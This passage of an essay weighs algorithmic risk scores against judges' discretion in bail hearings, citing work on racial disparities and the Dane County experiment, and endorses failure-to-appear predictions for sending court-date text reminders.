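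The usual defense of these tools is that judges already make predictions. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a tool with what the institution would do without it, and in bail hearings that is the judge's discretion. Wisconsin law requires judges to consider the risk of flight and new crime whether or not they have a score. But a judge who calls someone "a risk" need not say whether that means flight, a missed bus, shoplifting or murder, so nobody can calculate how often the judge is wrong. A written label can be checked, and Barenstein found the mistake in ProPublica's file because the reporters had published their data and definitions.

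This is a good answer to anyone who wants to remove the tool and leave the judge's discretion as it is, but a poor one to someone who wants fewer people detained on any forecast, whoever makes it. A legislature could, for example, allow detention only on proof that the defendant has done something specific, such as threatening a witness or fleeing in an earlier case. This would still involve a prediction, but it would be based on the defendant's own conduct.

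Judges may use a score inconsistently even when its target is stated. Studies that Bao and colleagues cite suggest that judges depart from a tool's advice more often for black defendants than for white ones. To learn whether a tool improves judges' decisions, a county has to compare decisions made with and without it, as the Dane County experiment did.

The objection is much weaker when the court uses predictions to offer help. A text reminder does no harm to someone who would have come to court anyway, and failure to appear (FTA) is a suitable label for choosing who gets one, because reminders are meant to prevent missed hearings.
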